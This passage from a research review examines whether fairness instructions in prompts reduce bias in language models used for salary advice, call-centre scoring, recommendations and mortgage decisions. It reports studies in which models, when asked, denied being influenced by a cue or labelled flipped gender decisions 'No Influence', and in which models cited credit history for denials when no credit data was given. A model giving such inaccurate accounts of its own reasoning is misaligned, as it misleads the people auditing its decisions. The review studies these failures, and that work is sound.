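|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | Fell from 46.8% to 34.9%, the largest drop | Largest drop, but still the largest gap |
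| Kimi K2.5 | Clear improvement | Improved |
| GPT-5.4 | Clear improvement | Improved |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Improved | Improved |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Improved | Improved |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Modest improvement from a low start | Among the largest relative improvements |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Modest improvement from a low start | Still the smallest gap |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Almost no change, slightly worse | Improved from a much higher start |
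| GLM 5.1 | Clearly worse | Worse |

Seven of the nine models improved in English, and all but GLM 5.1 improved in Hinglish. This is a good result for adding one eight-word sentence, but treatment is still far from equal. At a gap of 34.9%, two estimates that average ₹1,000,000 differ by about ₹350,000.

DeepSeek's results also depended on the language. The instruction helped in Hinglish but not in English, so a company that tested it in only one language would have been misled. GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only model that the instruction made worse in both languages. The gap measures the size of a difference but not its direction, so this result doesn't show whether GLM came to favour particular groups or just gave more scattered estimates.

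### Bias or scatter in the salary gaps

The improvements are ambiguous in the same way, because the average gap, like the flip rate, counts every difference between two answers, whatever caused it. Nair and colleagues set the temperature to 0, but a model's answer can still shift with any change in wording.

For each combination of profile and question, the team also ranked the groups by the number each group received, then calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 if the ranking is always the same and close to 0 if the rankings have almost nothing in common. In English, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest W, at 0.27, while Sarvam had 0.12 and DeepSeek 0.11. The team then compared the rankings across two or three wordings of each question. For Gemini 3 Flash, the correlation between the two least similar rankings averaged 0.61. For Sarvam it averaged −0.08, so a group that did well under one wording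 was no more likely to do well under another.

These figures cover all four subjects and come from prompts without the fairness instruction. They suggest that most of Sarvam's gap is general instability, with a smaller consistent preference. If so, the largest success in the study may be mainly a reduction in noise. Graduates would still benefit, since a salary estimate that changes by a third for no good reason is bad advice for anyone. But the instruction probably increased noise in Mistral's triage decisions, and neither result would show much about how the model treats particular groups.

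The average also gives very unequal weight to different kinds of bias, because the team compared every identifier with every other one in its category. The 30 regions make 435 pairs and the 24 castes make 276, but the five gender identifiers make only 10. Region and caste therefore account for 83% of the 852 pairs for each profile and question, and gender for about 1%. If the instruction had eliminated every gender gap and changed nothing else, the average would hardly have moved. An employer or careers service that cares mainly about gender or disability would need separate results for those categories.

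The average gap would also shrink if a model gave everyone more similar estimates, whatever their qualifications. Nair and colleagues measured how much the models' answers varied with a person's college, grades or experience, and found that the answers varied least on the starting-salary question. But they judged the fairness instruction only by the change in the average gap, so it remains unclear whether graduates with better grades still got higher estimates with the instruction in place.

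### Scoring call-centre agents

In the call-centre study, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues had models answer yes-or-no questions about an agent's performance, such as whether the agent greeted the customer. The models also rated their confidence and wrote coaching notes, with one score for the agent's strengths and another for areas to improve. These scores can affect an agent's pay and promotion.

The main test used 18 models and 3,000 real transcripts, with 30 questions and equal numbers of correct yes and no answers. The team changed 13 kinds of detail, including protected attributes such as gender, ethnicity, religion and disability, and other details such as the agent's past scores, the customer's status and how politely the agent spoke. Without a fairness instruction, the models' average flip rates ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%.

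Changing the agent's gender flipped 6.8% of answers on average. Using a name that suggested a different ethnicity flipped 6.0%, or 9.7% when the transcript also contained cultural cues, such as a few words of Spanish. Showing the model earlier coaching notes had the largest effect, flipping 16.4%. When the team repeatedly sent each model the original transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 1.3% of its answers, compared with 5.4% when a detail changed. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 9.0% and 10.9%, so most of its flips could be noise.

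They then added fairness wording to the prompt for eight models. The table shows the change in the flip rate and in the average difference between the two versions' improvement scores, which run from 0 to 100. Negative numbers are reductions.

| Model | Flip rate (points) | Improvement-score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.23 | −5.37 |
| Nova Lite | −3.85 | −3.18 |
| Nova Pro | −3.65 | −5.64 |
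| GPT-5 | −2.94 | −3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −2.47 | −5.14 |
| GPT-5 mini | −1.33 | −2.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −1.27 | −3.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.26 | −1.94 |

The flip rate fell in seven models and rose very slightly in Claude 3.5 Haiku. All the score differences fell, including those for confidence and strengths. A drop of 4 points is substantial when average flip rates start between 5% and 13%, though Mayilvaghanan and colleagues call the improvements modest. The results are also encouraging because they include GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which reason before they answer, unlike the models in the triage study.

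The drops are hard to compare with each model's starting point. Claude Sonnet 4's improvement scores differed by an average of 4.74 points in the main test, but the reported reduction is 5.14. An absolute difference can't fall below 0, so the two figures can't describe the same set of answers. The team also ran eight models on 1,200 synthetic transcripts, and the fairness test may have used those. If it did, the evidence that instructions work on long, real conversations is weaker than it looks.

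The comparison also gives only one figure per model, combining all 13 kinds of detail. Since coaching notes caused by far the most flips, the instruction might have worked mainly by getting models to disregard those notes, with little effect on flips caused by gender or ethnicity. That would be useful to a call centre, but it wouldn't show that the instruction reduced discrimination. The comparison doesn't include accuracy either, so a model could have become more consistent by giving the same answer more often.

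The authors work for Observe.AI, a company in this business, and one of them did the research as an intern there. The company has an interest in showing that a small change to a prompt can make automated scoring fair. But the paper describes the instruction as a preliminary step that leaves deep-rooted problems unresolved, and it recommends audits before companies use these systems.

### Job and news recommendations

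*Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) tested three small models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) as recommenders. The model received ten news articles a person had read, or ten jobs they had applied for, and suggested five more. The neutral prompt called the person "this user". Other versions used "him", "her" or "them", or a role that suggests an age, such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen". The news and job datasets each included 300 people.

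The team tried three wordings. The unbiased-role wording told the model that it was a recommender that doesn't discriminate by gender, age or other sensitive attributes. The general wording asked the model to reflect on potential biases and to avoid favouring or disfavouring any group. The named-attribute wording was almost the same as the general one but specified which attribute to be fair about.

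There is no single correct list of recommendations, so the team measured how much each group's list differed from the neutral one. One of their measures is Jaccard similarity, the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists of five that share three items contain seven different items in total, so their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. Exact matches are rare when a model makes up its own headlines, so the team also used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of two texts with a language model. They averaged the similarity for each group and measured unfairness as the spread of these averages, either the difference between the highest and lowest or the standard deviation. The neutral prompt always contained the same fairness wording as the prompts it was compared with.

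The table shows the difference between the most and least similar groups for job recommendations, using Jaccard similarity. Lower numbers are more even.

| Attribute and model | No instruction | Unbiased role | General | Named attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, Gemma | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Gender, Llama | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Gender, Mistral | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
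| Age, Gemma | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Age, Llama | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Age, Mistral | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

According to the abstract, the instructions improved fairness by up to 74%. That figure comes from Llama's job recommendations by age, where the general wording cut the standard deviation from 0.208 to 0.054. Eight of the nine results for age improved, but seven of the nine for gender got worse, and in Gemma the spread nearly tripled under every wording. For news, the results by gender were mixed. The paper's conclusion that fairness improves when models are told to avoid bias is therefore too general.

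The spread can also fall without the recommendations becoming fairer. Suppose men's lists have a similarity of 0.9 to the neutral list and women's have 0.7, a spread of 0.2. If an instruction lowered both to 0.3, the spread would be 0, even though mentioning anyone's gender would now change most of their recommendations. In the news test, the spread for age was close to 0 with or without an instruction because every age group's list had almost nothing in common with the neutral one. Rotar and colleagues note this and warn that the low spread doesn't mean the models were fair. The group gap has the same weakness.

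They therefore examined the similarities directly for the fairest combinations. For age, the named-attribute wording brought the lists closest to the neutral ones, so consistency did improve. For gender, the lists were closest with the unbiased-role wording or no instruction.

Even for age, it isn't obvious that the lists should match. A college student and a senior citizen who have applied for similar jobs may still want different ones, and a good recommender might reasonably take age into account. Along with the 74% improvement, the instruction may have made some recommendations worse. The team scored each list by how closely it matched other jobs in the person's own records. Llama's score for senior citizens was 0.41 without an instruction and either 0.26 or 0.36 with the general wording. The exact figure is unclear because the paper's text and its table of results disagree about which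 wording reduced Llama's accuracy most.

### News about women for women

The clearest side effect appeared in the news recommendations. When the prompt contained "her" and an instruction to be fair about gender, the lists contained many more words such as "women" and "she". Rotar and colleagues read the answers and found more stories about women's achievements and women's sport. The lists for "him" and "them" stayed largely the same.

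The reading history was identical in all these versions, so the model must have inferred an interest in women's news from the pronoun. The instruction to disregard gender made gender affect the recommendations more. This fits the overcorrection hypothesis from the hiring studies, that an instruction can strengthen a model's tendency to promote a disadvantaged group. A reader whose history is about football and the stock market asked for more of the same, though she might welcome some of these stories.

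The general instruction, which didn't mention gender, produced the most balanced use of male and female words across the three models, and the named-attribute instruction produced the least balanced. The two instructions differ in little else, so this is fairly direct evidence that naming an attribute can lead a model to bring it into its answer. However, the evidence comes from small models and a count of gendered words, and the named-attribute instruction produced the smallest gender spread in Llama's and Mistral's job recommendations.

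### Why these tasks might respond better

None of these studies tested why the instructions worked better than they did in triage, so the explanations that follow are conjecture.

Part of the difference may come from the form of the answer. A small shift in a salary estimate adds only a little to the average gap, but an equally small shift inside a triage model can move a borderline patient to another level, which counts as a full flip. An instruction that slightly disturbs a model's answers would therefore show up more in the triage results. This can't explain the call-centre results, where the answers were yes or no and the flip rate still fell in seven of eight models.

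Some models also had more room to improve. In the salary test, Sarvam started with the largest gap and improved the most, while DeepSeek improved only in the language where it had started much worse. Mistral and GPT-4.1 Nano were among the steadier models in triage before the instruction destabilised them. But Nemotron was by far the least stable triage model, and the instruction raised its flip rate too.

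The choice of model probably matters as well as the task. The instruction helped Gemini 3 Flash somewhat in both the triage and salary studies, reducing its group gap in one and its average pair gap in the other. It had little effect on DeepSeek V3.1 in triage or on its successor, V3.2, in English salary advice. The two studies share too few models to separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

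The simplest explanation is that the researchers changed less of the prompt. Nair and colleagues added one sentence, and Rotar and colleagues kept their changes to a minimum, so the answer-format instructions stayed in place. The triage study's fairness prompt left out parts of the baseline prompt. If the missing text caused many of the extra flips there, fairness instructions may be less disruptive than the triage results suggest. But they would not be harmless, because GLM 5.1's salary estimates and Gemma's job recommendations became more uneven even though the rest of the prompt had hardly changed.

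## Mortgage lending: instructions that change the stated reasons as well as the decision

US lenders must give reasons when they turn someone down for a loan, so a model that helps decide mortgage applications may also have to produce the reasons. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested how fairness instructions affect both the decisions and the reasons. As in the salary study, they added each instruction to an otherwise identical prompt, and the instructions helped some models and backfired in others. The instructions also changed the reasons that models gave for rejections.

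### One application, two neighbourhoods

The applications are real and date from 2023, taken from records that lenders must file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Lenders had denied all of them, and they came from California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas. Every home was in a neighbourhood where at least half the residents were Black, at least half were Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian.

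For the second version of each application, the team replaced the neighbourhood with one from the same metropolitan area that was at least 70% White and had a similar income. This produced 8,373 matched pairs. The applicant's income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio were the same in both versions. Only the lines giving the neighbourhood's income relative to the metropolitan area and the minority share of its population changed.

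The prompt never mentions the applicant's race, but it states the minority percentage, which serves as a proxy. This proxy is unusually direct, since a street address would only hint at the percentage. It also makes fairness instructions easier to apply, because they can name the exact line to ignore.

The models had to approve or deny each application. For a denial, they also chose from the nine standard reasons that lenders report to the government: debt-to-income ratio, employment history, credit history, collateral, insufficient cash, unverifiable information, incomplete application, mortgage insurance denied, and "Other".

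The team tested three small general-purpose models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) and Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further training on finance. Each model judged every application without a fairness instruction and with each of these three:

- The general instruction required fair and unbiased decisions that comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending.
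- The explicit ban told the model to consider only the application's financial characteristics. It said that neighbourhood demographics and other neighbourhood characteristics "must not influence your decision or reason codes".
- The examiner role told the model that it was a fair lending compliance examiner, and that any decision influenced by neighbourhood demographics would be illegal proxy discrimination.

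### Denial rates

Without an instruction, Llama 3.1 8B denied the minority-neighbourhood version of an application significantly more often in all 15 combinations of state and group. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where it denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the same applications when the neighbourhood was changed to a White one. The table shows each model's average gap over the 15 combinations, in percentage points. A positive number means more denials for minority neighbourhoods.

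| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| General instruction | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Explicit ban | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Examiner role | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The explicit ban more than halved Llama's gap, by far the largest improvement in the table. But it narrowed the gap by only 0.6 points for the finance model, a retrained version of the same Llama.

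The general instruction widened Qwen's gap by about two-thirds. The examiner role widened the gap in every model except Qwen. One possible reason is that the role conflicted with the surrounding text, which called the model a mortgage underwriting assistant.

Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether the gaps differed significantly between prompts, and their averages give each combination equal weight, so the 44 pairs from Black neighbourhoods in California count as much as the 1,690 from Hispanic neighbourhoods there. Three or four changed decisions among those 44 pairs would be enough to raise Qwen's average from 4.1 to 4.6, so the explicit ban may not have made Qwen worse. The same few pairs could not plausibly explain the drop in Llama's gap or the effect of the general instruction on Qwen.

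Even Llama's improvement is hard to interpret fully. The team published denial rates only for the prompt without an instruction, so the gap may have shrunk just because Llama started to deny almost everyone or almost no one. They also reported no flip rates, so the ban may have split the flips more evenly between the two directions without making them rarer, as the instruction did with Gemini in triage.

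### Reasons for denial

The team compared reasons only in pairs where the model denied both versions, so any differences in the reasons were for the same applicant and the same outcome.

Without an instruction, Mistral denied 20.9% of New York applications in both the Hispanic-neighbourhood and White-neighbourhood versions, so an audit of its decisions alone would have found nothing wrong. But it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of denials in the Hispanic-neighbourhood version and 7.7% in the White-neighbourhood version. In many comparisons, Llama cited collateral more often for minority neighbourhoods, even though the loan-to-value ratio, the prompt's direct measure of collateral, was the same in both versions.

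The table shows how often two reasons were significantly biased against minority neighbourhoods. With four models and 15 combinations of state and group, the maximum is 60.

| Reason cited more for minority neighbourhoods | No instruction | General instruction | Explicit ban | Examiner role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Other" | 20 | 35 | 15 | 29 |
| Credit history | 7 | 14 | 18 | 7 |

With the general instruction and the examiner role, the disparity against minority neighbourhoods in the use of "Other" was much more widespread. According to the paper's abstract, anti-bias prompts in general increased this disparity. The explicit ban, however, reduced it from 20 combinations to 15.

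The explicit ban had a different side effect, on how often Llama cited credit history. The prompt contained no information about anyone's credit history, and without an instruction Llama cited it about equally for both kinds of neighbourhood. With the ban, Llama cited it significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 10 of 15 combinations. In Illinois, the rate was 56.8% for Asian neighbourhoods and 44.3% for the neighbourhoods they were compared with. So the instruction that most narrowed Llama's denial gap also led it to invent more credit problems for people in minority neighbourhoods. This result fits a concern raised by Cook and Kazinnik (2025) in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, that instructions in a prompt might mask bias without removing it.

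These counts are a rough measure because a combination with more pairs is more likely to reach significance. If a prompt made a model deny more applications, there would be more pairs to compare, and the count could rise even if the disparity stayed the same size.

In Illinois, the general instruction widened the gap between the reasons Qwen gave for denials in Black and White neighbourhoods. Without an instruction, Qwen gave "Other" as the reason for 61.1% of denials in Black neighbourhoods and 46.2% in White ones, a gap of about 15 points. With the general instruction, the rates were 68.1% and 41.7%, a gap of about 26 points.

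The number of specific reasons moved in the opposite direction under the same change of prompt. With the general instruction, Qwen gave an average of 4.39 reasons for the minority versions and 5.21 for the White ones. Subtracting "Other" leaves about 3.7 specific reasons for an applicant in a Black neighbourhood and 4.8 for the same applicant in a White one. Qwen had mostly become vaguer, though someone who looked only at the number of reasons might conclude that it had become more lenient towards Black neighbourhoods.

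Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of 2018–2021 lending records which found that human lenders also use "Other" more for applicants of colour than for comparable White applicants. But the models differed from lenders on collateral. Lenders in the same records cited it less often for applicants of colour, while the models tended to cite it more for minority neighbourhoods.

In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) looked only at explanations. Veldanda told models that an applicant had been rejected or approved and asked them to explain why, changing only demographic details such as the name. Two models were also instructed either to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Reversing the decision changed the explanation more for some groups than for others, and the instructions reduced this disparity by 78%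 to 95%. They had no significant effect on differences in style, such as length and tone. However, Veldanda measured the absolute difference between pairs of explanations, so some of the measured disparity may be ordinary variation in wording.

### What Regulation B requires

A vague reason makes a denial harder to contest. If a lender cites the debt-to-income ratio, the applicant can check the figure, correct a mistake or pay off a debt before applying again. If the stated reason is "Other", the applicant doesn't know what to check or fix, and a regulator can't compare the reason with the file.

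Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's statement of reasons for a denial to "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", according to the text quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*. Referring to the lender's internal standards, or saying that the applicant's credit score was too low to qualify, is not enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, says in its official commentary (*Comment for 1002.9*) that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB says listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A lender that had enough information to decide can't give "incomplete application" as the reason.

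Several of the models' answers would be a problem under these rules if a lender passed them on unchanged. An unexplained "Other" is not specific. "Credit history" can't be an accurate reason when the prompt contained no credit history. Without an instruction, Qwen cited "incomplete application" in 78.1% of its denials for Black neighbourhoods in Illinois, even though it had decided those applications. It also often listed more than four reasons.

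None of the eight specific reasons covers the neighbourhood's minority share. If that share tipped the decision towards denial, citing any of the eight would leave out a factor that mattered, and stating the reasons accurately would amount to admitting discrimination. The lender has to stop the neighbourhood from affecting the decision, because better wording in the denial letter can't solve this problem.

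In April 2026 the CFPB (2026) amended Regulation B, but its list of changes does not include the rule on reasons. The amendment removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that harmed a protected group even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* now states that the Act does not recognise this kind of liability. Civil rights and community groups sued in October to stop the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them.

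Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to watch for proxy discrimination and notes that they can still be liable for unequal effects under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages. If unequal effects alone count for less under Regulation B, evidence of how a lender reached its decisions, including its stated reasons, becomes more important.

### Could the test have produced these results?

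Run-to-run noise is an unlikely cause. The researchers ran the models on their own hardware at temperature 0, and random changes in decisions would tend to cancel out in the denial gap.

The prompt format is a more serious concern. Each model is trained with particular markers around the system prompt and the user's message, but the team used one format for all four models instead of each model's own. The models still answered as requested, but they may have given the system prompt more or less weight than usual. The fairness instructions, which were in the system prompt, might therefore work better or worse in a normal deployment. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this and propose rerunning the test with the proper formats.

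Neighbourhood income also varied slightly within pairs, because the team matched it only to within 10%. If the White neighbourhoods were usually a little richer, income explains a small part of the gap, but such a small difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 20 points.

The lack of credit scores in the public records could matter more, because a model with too little financial information may rely more on the neighbourhood. Cook and Kazinnik found some support for this when they asked models to set interest rates for applicants who differed only in stated race. When the prompt gave only a credit score, Llama 3.1 8B charged Black applicants 0.59 percentage points more on average. Adding income, debt and other details reduced the difference to 0.05 points. But in the 70B version of Llama, the same details increased the difference from 0.13 to 0.32 points, so fuller information doesn't reliably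 reduce bias.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, included credit scores and signalled race through names. In 1,500 matched pairs, Llama 3.1 8B showed no racial gap in mortgage approvals. The same model had a 12-point gap in the neighbourhood test, so the gap depends on the test. The credit scores may explain the difference, or Llama may respond less to a name than to a stated minority percentage.

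All four models were also small (7 or 8 billion parameters), and lenders would more likely use larger ones. The newer models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested, partly on loan files, showed no significant racial differences. But those models nearly always identified the more transparent audits as audits, which makes it less certain that they would treat real applicants the same way.

### An instruction that closed the approval gap

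A very short instruction worked much better in a study of a larger model. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real mortgage applications and made six versions of each, combining two stated races with three invented credit scores. Without an instruction, GPT-4 Turbo was 8.5 percentage points less likely to approve the Black applicants and suggested interest rates for them that were 0.35 points higher.

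The team then put "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap disappeared at both low and high credit scores, and the interest-rate gap fell to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap.

The two mortgage studies differ in too many ways to show why their results differ. Bowen and colleagues used a larger model, supplied credit scores and stated the applicant's race, which may be easier for a model to disregard than a neighbourhood. They also tested proxies for race. Applicants with names that suggested they were Black were 1.3 points less likely to be approved, and applicants in the city with the largest Black share in their state were offered rates 0.06 points higher than those in the city with the smallest. But they ran these tests only without a fairness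 instruction, so their success with stated race does not show that the same instruction would work on the names and addresses in an ordinary loan file.

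## Experiments on why an instruction might backfire

A fairness instruction could make a model's decisions less stable in at least three ways. It might make the model use gender by mentioning it. It might make the model favor one group to offset presumed unfair treatment of that group. Or it might make the model reason for longer, which might turn slight leanings into different decisions. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of changed decisions.

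| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Naming the attribute | An instruction that names gender causes more flips than a general request for fairness. |
| Pushing back | Most of the extra flips favour the same group, usually one that has faced discrimination. |
| Added reasoning | Any instruction that lengthens the reasoning causes extra flips, even if it doesn't mention fairness. They disappear if the model has to answer immediately. |

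No published experiment seems to have compared all three on the same cases. Most of the relevant studies didn't include a fairness instruction, so they show only what could have happened in triage or lending.

### Naming the attribute

In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) had GPT-4o write short programs that predict things about people, such as whether they are a good credit risk, earn more than $50,000 or will reoffend. They generated 100 programs for each setting. A program counted as biased if changing a protected attribute changed its output for more than 10% of the people in the dataset.

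The simplest prompt listed the available facts about each person and told the model to choose the essential ones. A two-step prompt first asked the model what it would need to know and then showed it the list. Another prompt kept the two steps but first explained what protected attributes are and named one, such as sex. The table shows the share of programs that were biased.

| Attribute and task | Choose from list | Two steps | Two steps, attribute named |
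|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, credit | 21% | 1% | 0% |
| Age, income | 99% | 93% | 0% |
| Sex, income | 78% | 36% | 0% |
| Marital status, income | 93% | 87% | 0% |
| Age, reoffending | 82% | 86% | 0% |
| Sex, reoffending | 74% | 58% | 0% |
| Race, reoffending | 7% | 80% | 0% |

Naming the attribute removed the measured bias every time. The two steps alone did not, and they greatly increased the number of programs that used race to predict reoffending.

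This is strong evidence against the idea that mentioning an attribute always makes a model use it. But writing a program is an unusually easy case. Once GPT-4o was told that sex was protected, it tended to leave sex out of the program, and a program that never reads a person's sex can't respond to it. A triage model, by contrast, has the word "female" in its prompt when it answers. The test would also miss proxies for sex. The income data records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so a program could use that column to treat men and women differently and still score 0%.

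The best evidence for the naming explanation in direct decisions is still that the news recommender suggested more stories about women when told to be fair about gender.

### Forbidden words inside the model

Psychologists have found that telling people not to think of a white bear can make them think of it more. Several teams have looked for something similar in language models.

In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers) to detect a concept from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They compared prompts that forbade the concept, mentioned it plainly or left it out. The probes detected a forbidden concept much more easily than an absent one. When the activations were averaged over the whole text, they detected it nearly as easily as a plainly mentioned one. But at the last token, the forbidden concept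 was easiest to detect in the first few layers and then became harder to detect, while a plainly mentioned one remained detectable.

They also measured attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier tokens. On average, the model attended slightly less to the words for a concept when the concept was forbidden than when it was simply mentioned. A few of the model's attention heads, the components that carry out this process, attended more to those words when the concept was forbidden.

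The right comparison for a fairness instruction is plain mention of the concept, because the patient's record already states the gender. In most cases, forbidding a concept left it no more detectable than mentioning it did. Even a detectable concept need not affect the decision. Tripathy and Buckmann found that models can make fair mortgage decisions and still have biased internal representations.

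Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, told nine open models not to mention something, such as the Eiffel Tower, and measured the probability of the forbidden word. They report a rebound, in which the instruction makes the word more likely. But they mainly compare the word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability after a long stretch of other text. Any word is more likely to recur soon after someone has used it, so the prohibition may not be what causes the rebound. About 27% of the attention heads raised the forbidden word's probability and 30% lowered it.

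The clearest causal evidence comes from *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which tested prompts that ask for the capital of France but forbid the word "Paris". To cancel the instruction's effect at chosen layers, the researchers copied activations from a run without the prohibition into a run with it. When the model had avoided the forbidden word, cancelling the effect in the later layers raised the word's probability by up to 38 percentage points. When the model had used the word anyway, cancelling the effect lowered the word's probability by up to 15 points, which means the instruction had made the word more likely in those cases.

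Avoiding a word is different from disregarding a fact, though. A model can write "this woman" and still ignore her gender when assigning a triage level, or let it affect the level without mentioning it. None of these three experiments involved decisions about people. No published study seems to have used activations or attention to measure whether a fairness instruction increases a protected attribute's influence on a decision.

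The method that Karvonen and Marks used to neutralise race and gender could provide such a test. Researchers could neutralise gender inside the model with and without the fairness instruction, and count how many decisions change in each case. If more decisions changed with the instruction, gender would have had more influence.

### Pushing against an influence

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, had five models choose which of two groups to save from death. The groups differed in size and in gender, age, wealth, nationality or handedness. The models made each choice without a cue, with a cue that favoured one group, and with the same cue reversed to favour the other. One cue was a statement of the user's preference, and another was a claim that survey respondents preferred to save the favoured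 group. The team also used a set of everyday moral dilemmas and questions from BBQ, with the option to answer "can't be determined" removed.

In the life-saving test, the cues shifted choices by 15 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 point when the prompts were repeated without a cue. Of the statistically significant shifts, 17.7% went against the cue. That share was 10.5% for BBQ and 0.2% for the everyday dilemmas, so it depends heavily on the task.

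How often cues backfire also depends on the model. When GPT-5.2 ran without reasoning, about three-quarters of its significant shifts in the life-saving test and BBQ went against the cue, while DeepSeek V3.2 almost never shifted against a cue. In the life-saving test, cues that pushed a model away from a group it already preferred backfired 26.1% of the time, compared with 13.1% for cues that pushed it towards that group. Blandfort and colleagues point out that reducing bias usually means pushing a model away from its existing preference.

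When models wrote out their reasoning before a decision in which the instruction backfired, they typically discussed fairness or discrimination and often overcorrected. This resembles the overcorrection that training is suspected of causing in hiring decisions.

But these cues differ greatly from a fairness instruction. A model that resists a request to favour men may be behaving well, because the request is to discriminate, but it has no obvious reason to resist a request for equal treatment. It could still overcorrect if it took the fairness instruction as a hint that someone was being treated unfairly. Researchers could test this by warning the model about bias against women in one version of the prompt and bias against men in another. If the decisions shifted in favour of whichever group the warning named, overcorrection would be the likely cause.

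### Why asking the model is a poor check

After some of the choices, Blandfort and colleagues asked the models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and whether it had. In 78% of the trials from significant backfires, the model identified the cue correctly but said it had no effect. But in DeepSeek's few backfires in the life-saving test, it said 92% of the time that the cue had affected its choice.

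Some of the denials may have been true. Suppose a model saves the women 50% of the time without a cue and 70% of the time when a cue favours the men. If the cue only ever moves choices towards the women, then in 100 trials with the cue the model saves the women 70 times, and in about 50 of those 70 it would have saved them anyway. A denial is false only in the other 20, so the 78% figure is not a rate of false statements. But a denial still can't reassure anyone, since models usually gave one even in conditions where the cue had clearly changed their overall behaviour.

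Liu, Yu and Liu (2026), in *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, compared individual decisions more directly. They gave seven models dilemmas in which two people propose different solutions, each putting a different value first. The models chose a solution, gave a reason and labelled the influence of gender on their choice. When the researchers swapped which proposal came from the man and which from the woman, 5.6% to 9.9% of decisions changed, depending on the model. Between 69% and 99% of these changes favoured whichever proposal came from the woman, so random noise can't explain them.

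In GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Max, every flipped pair included at least one answer labeled "No Influence". Two small Llama models rarely gave that label and usually gave "Indirect Influence" instead. They also had the highest average flip rates of the seven models, so a model that labels its answers as influenced isn't necessarily fairer.

Asking a model whether it was fair is a poor check because the model is given only one version of the case. When it judges a woman's application, it has no decision about a man with the same record to compare. The explanation it generates may also sound plausible but may not describe how it reached its decision. Claude Sonnet 4's written reasoning about job applicants had the same problem.

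Liu and colleagues also checked whether their question about gender had caused the flips. When they asked Qwen3-Max for only its decision, without a reason or a label, its average flip rate rose from 3.4% to 4.2%. So directing the model's attention to gender may have made it slightly more consistent, the opposite of what the naming explanation predicts. But this check covered only one model, and the shorter prompt also removed the request for a reason.

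### Does reasoning harden small leanings?

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* tested three reasoning models with their thinking switched on and off. The models predicted people's income, reoffending and credit-card defaults at temperature 0, without a fairness instruction. The table combines the results for 41,404 matched pairs.

| | Same decision with thinking | Flip with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision without thinking | 37,208 | 3,508 |
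| Flip without thinking | 620 | 68 |

Thinking removed 620 of the original 688 flips but created 3,508 new ones. The flip rate rose from 1.7% to 8.6% overall, and it rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The group gap grew in four combinations, shrank in four and stayed about the same in one, so an audit of group gaps would have missed most of the change.

The researchers then cut each chain of reasoning into ten parts and made the model answer after each part. In the pairs where thinking created a flip, the model's probability of answering yes differed between the two versions by an average of 2.4 percentage points without thinking and 83.5 points after the full chain. Typically, the model kept its original answer for one version and gradually changed to the opposite answer for the other.

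The apparent growth of a small bias into a large one follows partly from how the researchers selected the pairs. They followed pairs that ended in disagreement, so the gap in those pairs had to grow. The excess of new flips is also less surprising given that 40,716 pairs could become flips and only 688 could stop being flips.

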